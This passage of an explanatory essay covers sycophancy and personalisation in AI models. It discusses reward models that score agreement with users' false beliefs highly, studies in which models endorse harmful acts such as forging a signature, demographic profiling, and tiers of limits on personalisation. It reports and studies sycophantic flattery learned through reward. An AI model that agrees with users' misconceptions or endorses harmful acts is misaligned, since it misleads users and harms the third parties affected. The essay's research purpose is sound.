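Suppose the base model agrees with the user about salt 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60–40. The reward gap is 0.41, as in the earlier example about long answers, and training at β = 10 raises the rate of agreement to 94%. If the base model agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to about 5%. A base model that gives the correct answer a high probability is therefore partly protected from learning to agree with users who are wrong.

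This differs in kind from a preference for long answers, even though the numbers are identical. The raters favour whichever view of salt the user expressed, and the reward model can see that view in the prompt. Pooled feedback can therefore teach a model to adapt to each user without any record of who the users are, and it may teach the model to tell people that they are right.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and choosing the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. These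 reward models thus favoured correcting answers on most questions, and a developer could look for the questions where they favoured agreement.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the salt example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 20%. This is the smallest change that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but it does not correct the base model's errors. It also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when an answer only implies it.

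Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares a misconception won't notice it. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI suspected of contributing to GPT-4o's sycophancy, do come from the person who wrote the prompt. Users are still the best judges of whether an answer was too long for them, so a developer could use their ratings to train the form of answers and rely on independent raters or factual checks for content.

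### A style guessed from age, sex or nationality

An assistant might guess that an older user wants a slower explanation, or that a woman wants a warmer one. The assistant should keep to the default until the user gives some evidence of what they want. Users seem to want this too, since participants in *PRISM-X* preferred to state their preferences rather than have an assistant infer them from demographics.

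A real average difference between groups can still be a poor guide to individuals. If 60% of a group wants short answers, an assistant that gives the whole group short answers will get the length wrong for the other 40%. The same people get the wrong length every time, and they may never learn why their answers differ from other people's. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the risk of essentialism and profiling, in which a system puts people into categories without their consent and treats the category as a description of the person.

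The same paper contains a good counterargument. A default suits some groups better than others, and people from minority communities may have to do more work to get a suitable answer. Refusing to guess leaves that work with them. It would be fairer to find out which groups the default serves badly and improve it, and to respond to what people write. A message in Spanish is direct evidence that the user reads Spanish. An assistant that answers a legal question should use the law of the place where the user needs it, because the question calls for it, and this requires no guess about what people of a particular nationality like.

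### Requests that cost someone else

When a request would harm other people, the user's satisfaction is not enough reason for the assistant to comply. Assistants should refuse to help with forgery, for example, no matter who asks or how often they have asked before. One test item in Cheng and colleagues' study involved forging a former supervisor's signature on some work and submitting it. Among answers that took a clear position on harmful actions like this, the 11 models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average.

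Most conflicts are less clear-cut, and the harm to others comes from the advice itself. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who received endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were also 13% more willing to use the model again. When participants in the study wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those with the endorsing model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the critical one.

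The study had no neutral condition, so the differences could come partly from criticism making people more apologetic. An apology also isn't always the right outcome. The best case for taking the user's side is that the assistant has heard only one account, the user came for help, and a Reddit community has no special moral authority. A friend or a lawyer may rightly be partial, but they can take someone's side without telling them they did nothing wrong. For ordinary conflicts, a sensible default is to raise the other person's likely point of view in a tone that suits the user, and leave the decision to them. The assistant should still include that point of view when the user has a stored preference for reassurance.

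### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits on personalisation, in which no lower tier can override a higher one. The first is the law, which excludes things like incitement to genocide and child abuse material for every user. Within the law, each organisation sets its own limits, so one developer might allow a model with far-right or far-left values while another permits only centrist positions. Users can choose whatever remains, including the style and reading complexity of answers.

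The paracetamol example shows that length doesn't belong entirely in the users' tier, because a choice of style can remove content that a higher tier should protect. Flattery is a different problem. It is mostly legal, so the decision falls to companies, which have a commercial reason to permit it if people prefer assistants that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require sycophancy tests before a model is released.

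A defender of user autonomy would object that most of these limits treat adults like children. Kirk and colleagues list control over the model's behaviour among the main benefits of personalisation. They also cite John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others. On that view, only the fourth case, where others are harmed, clearly justifies overruling the user. The assistant should agree to leave out warnings, or to give an hour of uncritical encouragement before an exam, if that is what the user wants.

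This is a strong argument for following choices that people have actually made. If someone writes "I've read the label, skip the safety advice", the assistant should normally skip it. If someone asks for a pep talk, it can write one without claiming to have assessed their chances of passing. The argument is much weaker for adaptation based on inference, and Kirk and colleagues don't assume that people would endorse the results on reflection. A user who types "keep it short" has not chosen to go without a warning they don't know exists, and a user whose memory profile makes the assistant more agreeable has not asked it to agree with them.
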